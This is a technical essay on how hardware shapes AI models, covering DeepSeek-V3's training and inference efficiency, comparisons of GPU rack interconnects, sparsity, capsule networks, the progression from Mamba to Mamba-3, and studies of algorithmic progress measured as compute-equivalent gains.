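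With these measures, DeepSeek's training reached 39% of the chip's 16-bit peak, and the GPUs waited for the pipeline for only about a tenth of each step. Meta reached 38 to 43% training Llama 3 on H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek's figure somewhat overstates its efficiency, because it did most of its matrix products in 8 bits, which the chip can process at up to twice the 16-bit speed.

DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody knows how much difference the slower links made. It would probably have made some of the same choices on H100s, because the four-server rule reduces InfiniBand traffic and H100 servers commonly have the same InfiniBand ports. Developers outside China, such as OpenAI and Mistral, also chose MoE. It is unclear whether the rule made the model worse, because Zhao and colleagues tested such techniques mainly on smaller models.

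The rules may have mattered more by limiting the number of chips. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but the company deployed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call policy and regulatory constraints. Despite losing more than half its NVLink bandwidth, the team kept its GPUs about as busy as Meta's by changing the model and the software, so in this case slower hardware did not reduce progress proportionally.

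### Why generating text leaves matrix units idle

A language model processes a prompt with large matrix products but generates its answer one token at a time. The computer caches the keys and values of all previous tokens to avoid recomputing them, so each step multiplies the weight matrices by a single vector. As in the roofline example, an H100 does this at about 0.3% of its peak speed.

Operators get more work from each GPU by serving many users together, but each user then gets a slower answer. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* measured this trade-off for a reasoning model of DeepSeek-V3's size and design on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. With four requests at a time, each user received 286 tokens per second and each GPU processed 61, counting prompts as well as answers. With 16,130 requests at a time, each user received 18 tokens per second and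 each GPU processed 14,659. The estimated cost per million tokens fell from $10.12 to $0.04.

Batching does not reduce the cost of reading caches, because every conversation has its own. At 16 bits per number, Llama's 405-billion-weight model stores 516 KB for each token of a conversation, according to Zhao and colleagues. After 100,000 tokens that comes to 52 GB, and reading it at the H100's memory bandwidth takes 15 milliseconds for every new token. (In practice, several GPUs would share this work.)

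DeepSeek-V3 stores only 70 KB per token, so the same conversation takes up 7 GB and the chip can read it in about 2 milliseconds. Its multi-head latent attention uses a learned matrix to compress the keys and values of all heads into one list of 576 numbers per layer. The cache holds only this list, and all 128 heads use it, so the GPU does about 240 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads, compared with 16 for the Llama model. This takes more arithmetic than ordinary attention, but the GPU can do the extra work in time it would otherwise spend waiting for memory.

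DeepSeek-V3 can also generate more than one token per step. An extra one-layer module predicts the token after next. At the following step, the full model processes the new token and the prediction together and checks whether it would have chosen the same token. If so, it has produced two tokens while reading the weights once; otherwise, it discards the prediction. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of predictions were right and that generation became 1.8 times as fast, though total throughput fell slightly.

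LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), by the group behind the serving software SGLang, found a similar gain of 1.87 times with prompts of about 128,000 tokens, with almost no loss of throughput. Some newer systems guess further ahead, and Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* includes a setup for a later DeepSeek model that guesses six tokens at a time. Each additional guess helps less, because one wrong guess makes all the later ones useless. DeepSeek introduced the module mainly to improve training by having the model predict further ahead, and the model can run without it.

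### How fast the links allow an answer to be

Spreading a model over more chips means that each has fewer weights to read, but the chips must then exchange more data. Zhao and colleagues calculated the limit that this sets for DeepSeek-V3. They assume one expert per GPU and 32 tokens at a time, each of which travels to nine experts. Over a 400-gigabit InfiniBand port, the outward and return exchanges take

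$$\frac{(1 + 2)\text{ bytes} \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000}{50\text{ GB/s}} \approx 121\text{ microseconds}.$$

The GPUs alternate between two batches, computing on one while the other's tokens are in transit. Each batch needs its own exchanges, so a layer takes at least 242 microseconds. All 61 layers take at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. Over the NVLink of a 72-GPU rack, at 900 GB/s each way, each batch's exchanges take 6.7 microseconds per layer, and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

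Zhao and colleagues call the second figure purely theoretical, and there are good reasons to doubt that a rack could reach it. Their measurements show that even a tiny message takes 3.3 microseconds over NVLink. Two exchanges per layer would add about 6.7 microseconds of delay, which is as long as the transfer itself takes. One expert per GPU would also require at least 256 GPUs, but the rack has only 72, so each GPU would hold about 9.3 billion weights. Reading them once at 8 bits each would take 1.2 milliseconds, but 1,200 tokens per second leaves only 0.8 milliseconds for the entire step.

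The fastest speed SemiAnalysis measured on the rack was 286 tokens per second per user, about a quarter of the theoretical limit. That run used multi-token prediction, which the calculation leaves out. B200 servers with only eight GPUs on NVLink were slightly faster, at 309. They exceeded the InfiniBand limit because they kept each model copy's experts within eight GPUs, so tokens could reach them without crossing the network.

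### When a 72-GPU rack helps

SemiAnalysis's test comes closest to a controlled comparison of links, because both systems used the same GPU generation, model and serving software. The rack connects all 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s each way, while each B200 server connects only eight at that speed and communicates with other servers at 50 GB/s per GPU.

| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | Rack, tokens/s per GPU | B200 servers, tokens/s per GPU | Ratio |
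|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,780 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

Links that were 18 times as fast made almost no difference when the systems generated text for each user at low or very high speeds. At low speeds, both systems process such large batches that they can overlap data exchanges with arithmetic. At very high speeds, they serve so few users that there is little data to exchange.

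The benefit in the middle comes partly from memory. None of the B200 settings that SemiAnalysis lists spreads the experts over more than eight GPUs, so each GPU holds 32 experts per layer. If a batch uses all of them, the GPU must read about 47 GB of 4-bit weights at every step, which takes 5.9 milliseconds. The rack can spread the experts over 32 GPUs, which cuts this to about 1.5 milliseconds.

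The peak ratio of 4.39 is uncertain because the rack's throughput at 125 tokens per second per user appears to be interpolated. The nearest rack settings that SemiAnalysis lists gave users 91 and 164 tokens per second, and throughput per GPU fell from 7,698 to 1,149 between them. On such a steep curve, a system that is modestly faster for each user appears to have several times the throughput when compared at the same speed per user. The rack also costs 13% more per GPU-hour, which reduces its largest cost advantage to 3.87 times.

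A comparison using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is weaker evidence about the effect of links. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, the rack's highest throughput per GPU was 3.1 times that of a B200 server. But at its best setting, the rack generated text on groups of only eight GPUs, and an ordinary server also connects eight by NVLink. Much of the difference probably came from using separate GPUs to read the prompts.

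Software can change such results within months. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), each GPU in the rack generated 7,583 tokens per second in June, 2.7 times as many as an H100. By September, LMSYS had raised this to 9,087, or to 13,386 with 8-bit attention and 4-bit experts. The higher figure was 4.8 times the H100's rate.

### Rubin's faster links

NVIDIA says it doubled NVLink bandwidth in Rubin largely because MoE models need it, and claims up to twice the throughput for all-to-all exchanges. The ordinary network improved even more, to 200 GB/s per GPU, four times the speed in SemiAnalysis's B200 test. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, that would raise the limit without NVLink from 67 to about 270 tokens per second.

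Early measurements of Rubin vary widely. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's systems, reported up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on a GB200 rack at the same speed per user. The gap was largest at moderate speeds, where throughput on the older rack falls steeply. MLPerf benchmark results that Nvidia lists show a much smaller gain on DeepSeek-R1. Dividing by the number of GPUs gives about 16,400 tokens per second for Rubin, 9,400 for the GB300 and 7,300 for the GB200. Rubin is thus 1.75 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 and 2.3 times as fast as the GB200, with 2.75 times the memory bandwidth of either.

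The speedup between earlier chips also depends on how fast each user receives tokens. In MLPerf's offline test, where no user is waiting, NVIDIA reported 3.2 times as many tokens per GPU on the GB200 as on the H200, although MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, had not verified the H200 result. SemiAnalysis found a ratio of 5.7 when each user received 65 tokens per second. A speedup figure for a new chip therefore means little without the speed at which users get their answers.

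### Separate chips for reading and writing

Processing a prompt mostly requires arithmetic, while generating an answer mostly requires memory bandwidth. Operators therefore often run the two phases on separate GPUs, and the GPUs that process the prompt send their cache to those that generate the answer. DeepSeek does this in its own service and spreads the experts over a different number of GPUs for each phase. In the setup with six guesses, four Rubin GPUs process prompts and four generate text.

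Nvidia has also tried to make a different chip for each phase. In 2025 it announced Rubin CPX for reading prompts, with 128 GB of graphics-card memory instead of HBM. By its main conference in 2026, Nvidia had turned to chips for generating text. ServeTheHome reports that company representatives all but dismissed the CPX when asked, and said Nvidia was concentrating on adding Groq's processors to Rubin systems. Nvidia never officially cancelled the CPX. A GPU already reads prompts efficiently, so a special chip would help less there than in generating text.

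The Groq 3 chip has only 500 MB of memory, but all of it is on the chip and delivers 150 TB/s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference*. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB at 22 TB/s. The Groq chip peaks at 1,200 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, so it needs 8 FLOP per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, whereas Rubin needs about 800. Multiplying an 8-bit matrix by a vector takes 2 FLOP per byte, so by the roofline rule it could run at 25% of peak on the Groq chip and 0.25% on Rubin.

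The disadvantage is low memory capacity. A rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 GB, while DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 380 GB even in Nvidia's 4-bit format. Nvidia therefore pairs the Groq chips with Rubin GPUs, which process the prompt. Nvidia says both kinds of chip then work on every layer as the model generates its answer.

In August 2026, NVIDIA announced that the Groq system was in full production. It cited an Artificial Analysis benchmark in which the system ran Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context and generated 3,400 tokens per second. One Rubin GPU needs 1.4 milliseconds to read 31 billion 8-bit weights, so it could generate only about 700 tokens per second without guessing tokens ahead. A full Groq rack could read the same weights in less than a microsecond, but at 3,400 tokens per second each token takes 294 microseconds. If the test used a full rack, reading weights accounts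 for very little of that time. Most of it probably goes to steps that must happen in order, including exchanges between chips in each layer, and more memory bandwidth would not shorten those steps.

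## 2017–2026: designs that fitted the hardware badly, and how some were changed

The networks described so far do most of their arithmetic in dense matrix products. Since 2017, researchers have also worked on networks that do much of their arithmetic in other ways or try to skip part of it. These designs are a better test of the selection claim than the history of the 1980s and 1990s.

### Capsule networks

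Each neuron in an ordinary network outputs one number. In 2017, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed using capsules, which each output a list of numbers that might describe the position and angle of part of an object. Each capsule uses small matrices to predict the outputs of capsules in the next layer. A procedure called routing by agreement then sends each capsule's output mainly to the next-layer capsules on which several predictions agree. According to Hooker, capsules were meant to better handle rotated objects and the arrangement of parts, both of which convolutional networks handle poorly. Early press reports called capsules an "amazing breakthrough", according to *Are Capsule Networks Still Relevant or Headed for the Trash?* (Noor, 2025).

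In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Google researchers Barham and Isard (2019) found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably efficiently on a CPU but badly on GPUs and TPUs. Fast software for those chips relies on a small set of hand-tuned kernels, none of which fitted capsules. The best option in TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main software packages, was to build the operation from existing kernels, but the program then copied and rearranged about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed.

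A compiler could also generate a new kernel automatically, but the compilers of the time handled only small pieces of code. Even for an ordinary convolution, the result was still 8 times slower after an hour's search. One compiler found a kernel that beat hand-written CUDA code after about 17 minutes, but a whole network needs many kernels, and they have to arrange data in memory in compatible ways.

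Hooker writes that the performance of capsules "falls off a cliff" on chips optimised too heavily for matrix multiplication. The details suggest that software caused at least as much of the problem as the circuits did. Barham and Isard argue that accelerators lead programmers to perfect a few large, inflexible kernels, which keeps making old benchmarks faster but makes new ideas harder to try.

Slow kernels probably discouraged people from working on capsules, but that doesn't mean capsules would otherwise have succeeded. Barham and Isard tested speed, not accuracy. Routing is also inherently slow, and much of the later research is about speeding it up or replacing it, so some of the slowness would remain on any chip. To show that hardware held back a better design, someone would need a capsule network that learned more than a convolutional one from the same number of FLOPs on a realistic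 task.

### Why scattered zeros don't save time

Pruning removes weights from a network, usually those closest to zero, often with little loss of accuracy. Hooker wrote in 2020 that pruning was a very successful way to compress networks, but that the chips and kernels of the time could not exploit it when the removed weights were scattered.

If 90% of the weights in a matrix are zeros in random places, multiplying by it needs only a tenth of the FLOPs. But a matrix unit works on whole blocks and can skip a block only if every entry is zero. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, for a 4-by-4 block and about two in a trillion for a 16-by-16 block.

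A program could instead multiply only the remaining weights, using the ordinary cores. On an H100, these run at about a seventh of the matrix units' speed, so pruning has to remove more than 86% of the weights before this method is faster. The real threshold is higher, because the program must also record where each remaining weight belongs and fetch the matching inputs from scattered addresses.

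Pruning is more likely to save time when a chip generates text for one user, because it then spends most of its time reading weights. If every remaining 16-bit weight needs another 16 bits to record its position, removing half the weights saves no memory traffic, but removing 90% cuts it by 80%.

### Nvidia's 2:4 pattern

In 2020, Nvidia gave the A100's matrix units a mode that skips half the weights, provided that at least two in every group of four neighbouring weights are zero. If a group contains 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, the chip stores 0.9 and −0.4 and records their positions, 1 and 4. Each position takes two bits, so four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36. The matrix unit uses the positions to select the two matching inputs out of four, and does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same amount of work, so no part of the circuit has to wait for another, and peak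 speed doubles.

The pattern can't save more than half the arithmetic, even if the network could do without 90% of its weights. Developers also usually have to train the network further after pruning to recover its accuracy.

Few large models have used the hardware's ability to skip zeros. Meta and DeepSeek trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with dense matrix products, and they measure utilisation against the dense peak speed. Nvidia also advertises a smaller gain from skipping zeros on its latest chip, Rubin. Rubin's headline 4-bit speed, which assumes some values are zero, is 1.4 times its dense speed, while the same assumption doubled the H100's speed. The hardware was available first and most developers left it unused, so a chip's peak speed does not by itself determine which networks people build.

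Developers found a larger saving in mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its weights for each token, which is equivalent to setting the other 94.5% to zero. But the unused weights make up whole experts, so the chip still multiplies only dense matrices.

### Mamba and the scan

State-space models are a modern kind of recurrent network. Like an LSTM, they carry a state of fixed size from token to token, so they need no cache that grows with the text. For one number $x_t$ from a token's list, the basic step is

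$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{T} h_t.$$

The state $h_t$ is a list of N numbers. The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state to keep, $B_t$ how to write the new input into it, and $C_t$ what to read out.

S4, an early version, used the same A, B and C for every token, so a program could calculate the outputs for a whole sequence as one long convolution, which GPUs do quickly. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reports that S4 generated about 60 times as many tokens per second as an ordinary transformer on one A100, with batches large enough to fill the memory.

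In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, in which A, B and C depend on the current token, so the network can store important words and ignore others. This made the network much better at language, but a convolution could no longer do the calculation.

Mamba can still train in parallel because, unlike an LSTM, it applies no function such as tanh to the state between steps. Two steps therefore combine into one step of the same form:

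$$h_2 = a_2(a_1h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2b_1 + b_2).$$

A program can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This procedure, called a scan, takes nine rounds for 512 tokens.

The scan removes most of the waiting, but it multiplies numbers entry by entry on the ordinary cores. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, acknowledge that Mamba was less efficient than a transformer because it left the matrix units idle. Odemuyiwa, Owens and colleagues (2026), in *Mambalaya*, count 24 operations in a Mamba layer and 8 in a transformer layer. Only 7 of the 24 resemble matrix products, compared with 6 of the 8. If a program runs the 24 one after another, 99% of its memory traffic is intermediate results. They estimate that eliminating this traffic would make a layer 5.8 times faster at reading a prompt and 3.8 times faster at generating text,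 and they propose a special chip that would eliminate it.

### Mamba-2 turns the scan into matrix products

Dao and Gu took the opposite approach and changed the model to suit existing chips. To see how, start with an empty state and write out the recurrence in full. Each output is a sum over all the tokens so far:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C_t^{T} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s x_s.$$

In Mamba, $A_t$ is a diagonal matrix, so each of the N numbers in the state fades at its own rate. Mamba-2 gives them all the same rate, $A_t = a_t I$, where $a_t$ is a single number between 0 and 1 and I is the identity matrix. The product of the A's is then also a single number, which can move to the front:

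$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1})\,(C_t^{T}B_s)\, x_s.$$

Now put the fading factors into a matrix L, with zeros wherever s is later than t, and stack the B's, C's and inputs of all tokens as the rows of matrices. The whole sequence becomes

$$Y = (L \odot CB^{T})\,X.$$

This is attention without softmax. C, B and X act as the queries, keys and values, and L reduces the influence of older tokens. If each number in the state decayed at its own rate, L would have to be N different matrices, and the calculation would not reduce to these two products.

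The two forms agree in a small example. Suppose N is 1, B and C are always 1, a is always 0.5, and the inputs are 1, 2 and 4. The recurrence gives states of 1, then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, then 1.25 + 4 = 5.25. The last row of the matrix form gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4, which is also 5.25.

Neither form is ideal for training. The recurrence needs little arithmetic but does not use the matrix units, while the matrix form uses them but its cost grows with the square of the sequence length. Mamba-2 therefore divides the sequence into chunks of, say, 128 tokens:

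1. Within each chunk, compute the outputs with the matrix form.
2. With another matrix product, work out what each chunk adds to the state.
3. Pass the state from chunk to chunk.
4. Multiply each chunk's C by the state that enters it, and add the result to the outputs.

Only the third step is sequential, and it does very little arithmetic. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the chunked method's total as about 8TN² FLOP for T tokens, when the chunk length and the width of a head both equal N. For 8,192 tokens and N = 128, that is 1.1 billion FLOP per head, compared with 34 billion for the full matrix form, the same as ordinary attention. The plain recurrence takes 0.67 billion, based on the paper's count for a single step. The chunked method therefore does 60% more arithmetic than the recurrence, but does nearly all of it on the much faster matrix units.

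Other designs train in chunks too. Linear attention, which dates from 2020, drops softmax, which allows computing $Q(K^TV)$ instead of $(QK^T)V$. The size of $K^TV$ doesn't depend on the sequence length. The simplest form of linear attention is Mamba-2 with every $a_t$ equal to 1. Gated DeltaNet, which Nvidia's coding agent later sped up on a B300, modifies this scheme by erasing some of what the state already holds for a key before storing a new value under that key.

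### How much faster Mamba-2 is

Dao and Gu report that their program was 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's scan. It also allowed a state at least eight times as large with little slowdown. The program was faster than FlashAttention-2 on sequences longer than about 2,000 tokens, and six times faster at 16,000.

Somvanshi and colleagues point out that the 2-to-8-fold figure comes from timing a single layer's core operation on one A100, with a state size of 64. The rest of the model doesn't change, so a complete model gains less. When Lahoti and colleagues timed complete models reading prompts, a Llama model with about 1 billion weights took half as long as Mamba-2 to read 512 tokens and three quarters as long to read 16,384. The Mamba models were probably somewhat larger, which would explain part of the gap.

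The Llama model and Mamba-2 took about equally long to read a prompt and then generate text at 512 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, the Llama model took 6.6 times as long as Mamba-2 because it had to read a growing cache for every token it generated.

### What Mamba-2 gave up

Dao and Gu say that losing separate fading rates slightly reduced Mamba-2's expressive power. In their tests, a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion weights still outperformed a Mamba of similar size and Pythia-6.9B, a transformer trained on the same data with more than twice as many weights. Lahoti and colleagues, however, say that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba when both generate text at the same speed, because its designers concentrated on training.

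Successive simplifications had also removed the ability to reverse the sign of a network's state. A network can use this ability to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, by flipping the state at every one and leaving it unchanged at every zero. A one-layer LSTM can learn to do this. Mamba and Mamba-2 cannot, because they multiply the old state only by positive numbers, which can shrink it but never reverse its sign. S4 had used complex numbers, which can rotate a state, but Mamba replaced them with real numbers.

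Lahoti and colleagues write that these simplifications mostly preserved performance on language. Ordinary language benchmarks would therefore have shown little of the loss.

### Mamba-3 restores some of it

Mamba-3, which Lahoti and colleagues published in March 2026, makes three changes to Mamba-2. First, the new input to the state now combines the current token with the previous one. The model therefore doesn't need the separate small convolution that most such models had needed.

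Mamba-3 also brings back rotation. A half turn at every one and no turn at every zero solves the counting problem above. Rotating the state directly would break the matrix form, but Lahoti and colleagues show that rotating B and C by the accumulated angle gives the same outputs, so the chunked method still works. On tests with longer strings than the models had trained on, Mamba-3 scored 100% at odd-or-even counting and Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, on a scale adjusted for guessing. (The paper says that Mamba-2 does no better than chance on such tasks, but its own results give it 48% on arithmetic without brackets.)

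The remaining change affects generation, where each head updates a state matrix of N by P numbers for every new token, P being the width of the head. The update takes about 5NP FLOP and moves at least 2NP bytes, or 2.5 FLOP per byte, far below the H100's balance of about 295. Mamba-3 can therefore widen each input from one column to four. The chip reads the same state but does about four times as much arithmetic with it, now as a small matrix product. For a state of 128 by 64, this raises the ratio from 2.4 to 7.3 FLOP per byte. The matrix units are still mostly idle, but the extra arithmetic adds little time.

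Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the models' average accuracy on standard language tests and their scores on SWDE and FDA, two tests of extracting facts from documents. The last column gives the time the core operation takes in one generation step for 128 sequences on an H100.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | SWDE | FDA | Time per step (ms) |
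|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 | |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 | 0.257 |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 0.203 |
| Mamba-3, one column | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 0.156 |
| Mamba-3, four columns | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 | 0.179 |

The four-column model's lead over the transformer grew from 0.7 points at 180 million weights to 2.2 points at 1.5 billion, though both sizes are very small by current standards. The extra columns slowed training, with the four-column model taking 20% longer than the one-column model to process 16,384 tokens.

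Mamba-3 is faster than Mamba-2 partly because Lahoti and colleagues wrote its generation kernel in a lower-level language than the Triton kernels they compared it with. They also say that Mamba-3 matches Mamba-2 with half the state size and therefore half the delay. In their timings, however, the smaller four-column version of Mamba-3 takes 0.137 milliseconds and the larger Mamba-2 takes 0.203, a reduction of about a third.

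### Hybrid models

The transformer has a large lead on SWDE and FDA because attention can look up any earlier token in its cache, while a state-space model has to compress everything into its state. Lahoti and colleagues expect developers to use state-space layers mainly in hybrids, which keep a few attention layers. Their hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5 on SWDE and 65.9 on FDA, better than the pure transformer on both.

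Developers have adopted this combination. Odemuyiwa and colleagues list Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral AI and IBM among the companies that use Mamba. Lahoti and colleagues name large hybrids with Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet layers from Nvidia, Tencent and Moonshot AI's Kimi team, and say these models match pure transformers at much higher efficiency.

Jamba, an earlier hybrid, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and also uses mixtures of experts. Somvanshi and colleagues report that, with 8,000 tokens of context on one A100, it produced about three times as many tokens per second as Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts transformer. A later version of Jamba needs 9 GB of cache for a text of 256,000 tokens, while a comparable transformer with 70 billion weights needs 80 GB. At the H100's memory bandwidth, reading those caches would take 2.7 and 24 milliseconds per new token. Somvanshi and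 colleagues consider the smaller cache a more durable advantage than the speedup because it follows from the design, not from how well someone wrote a kernel.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Models that train in parallel share a theoretical limit. A transformer with 61 layers carries out the same number of sequential steps for each token, however long the text is. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of simple counting gates. Lahoti and colleagues cite a proof that the same limit applies to practical state-space models, even though they are recurrent. These models' steps are so simple that a program can merge them in parallel.

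Tracking shuffled cups is a standard example. Someone puts different objects under five cups, shuffles the cups many times and asks where each object is. An LSTM can update the arrangement after every shuffle. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't do this for arbitrarily long sequences. More layers would help, because merging shuffles in pairs combines 1,024 of them in ten rounds, but longer sequences would need even more layers. For some other problems, such as simulating an arbitrary computer program, nobody knows how to merge the steps this way.

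Some linear recurrent models avoid part of the limit. The update matrices in Gated DeltaNet's relatives mix the numbers in the state instead of only shrinking them, and these models can still be trained in chunks. Lahoti and colleagues cite work showing that if such models can also reverse the state, they can tell whether a count is odd or even and, under mild assumptions, solve any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory.

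A language model can also get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. Every token it generates becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers again, so writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning lets the model apply up to 61,000 layers in sequence. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle and then needs only the latest one to work out the next. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any ordinary step-by-step computation, though training may not find the weights that do so.

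Generating those steps one token at a time is slow on current hardware, so parallel training saves time partly by postponing sequential work until someone uses the model.

### Whether hardware shuts out good ideas

Yazdanbakhsh (2025) writes in *Beyond Moore's Law* that the hardware lottery speeds up progress by concentrating effort on ideas that current machines run well, but can delay ideas that they run badly. He worries that specialised AI chips may narrow the choice of algorithms too early.

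Mamba is the best evidence that researchers can rewrite a good idea to suit the hardware. Mamba-2, a version made of matrix products, appeared about six months after the first paper, and developers soon used it in large models. It dropped the separate fading rates so that it could use matrix units. Rotation, which was also missing, later ran on the same hardware with almost no slowdown, so its absence for more than two years had more to do with what researchers were looking for than with what the chips could run.

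Rewriting also takes unusual skill. Few inventors of new architectures can write kernels as well as Tri Dao, who co-wrote all three Mamba papers and led the work on FlashAttention. Coding agents may make this less of an obstacle.

The number of good ideas that failed because nobody rewrote them to fit the hardware is hard to estimate, since few measurements of such ideas exist. Capsule networks are a well-known example largely because two systems researchers tried to run them and published what went wrong.

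## 2019–2026: experiments on how far algorithmic gains depend on compute

A new training algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 10¹⁹, the gain is 10. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured progress in image classifiers this way and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

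A single number can describe an algorithmic gain only if the saving is the same at every compute budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) therefore define the gain as a function of compute. If the old algorithm with C FLOP performs as well as the new one with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that budget. When f is constant, even people with only a few chips can find and use the improvement. When f grows with C (a scale-dependent gain), much of the benefit appears only with a lot of hardware.

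### The 22,000-fold estimate

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted scaling laws that also accounted for the date. If later models predicted text better than earlier ones with the same size and amount of data, they attributed the difference to better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total algorithmic gain at 22,000-fold, compared with about 32-fold from Moore's law over ten years.

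Compute budgets grew as algorithms improved over this period, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI, the research institute where most of Ho's team worked, acknowledges this in its summary of the paper and adds that an innovation's benefit depends on model size. Suppose developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only made the transformers bigger. If transformers save more compute at larger budgets, the fit would show steady algorithmic progress even in years when nobody improved the algorithm. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a similar example to argue that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact.

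Developers also don't choose the amount of training data at random, so comparisons of published models can underestimate how much data helps and attribute some of its benefit to algorithms. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives a first rough estimate that this bias overstates the rate of algorithmic progress ninefold.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which bases a newer estimate on benchmark scores, had too few models trained with widely different amounts of compute to test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. A proper test requires training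 old and new designs with several different amounts of compute.

### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer with 3.6 million weights. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU in the fully connected part | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
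| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

The components' combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Based on the separate tests, reverting four components to older versions should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was only 1.33. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a modern network than among the older components it was designed for. These figures come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9, so the figures are imprecise.

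They took estimates from other papers for three improvements they could not easily test: about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 in the older estimate unexplained.

### LSTMs and transformers at many sizes

The team then trained three kinds of network on web text. The modern transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. The third kind was a transformer with the four components reverted, to resemble the 2017 design. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind and fitted the best results at each budget with

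$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text completely.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

A small difference in α has a large effect. To bring the loss down to a distance ℓ above 1.9, a network needs compute proportional to $\ell^{-1/\alpha}$. Halving that distance takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the modern transformer and 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as

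$$\ell^{-(1/0.067\,-\,1/0.093)} \approx \ell^{-4.2}.$$

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a distance of 3.4, and 29 times as much at a distance of 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The advantage from refinements made since 2017 barely grew with compute. The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, and the fitted values imply that the modern version's advantage grows only about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also made little difference to the slope.

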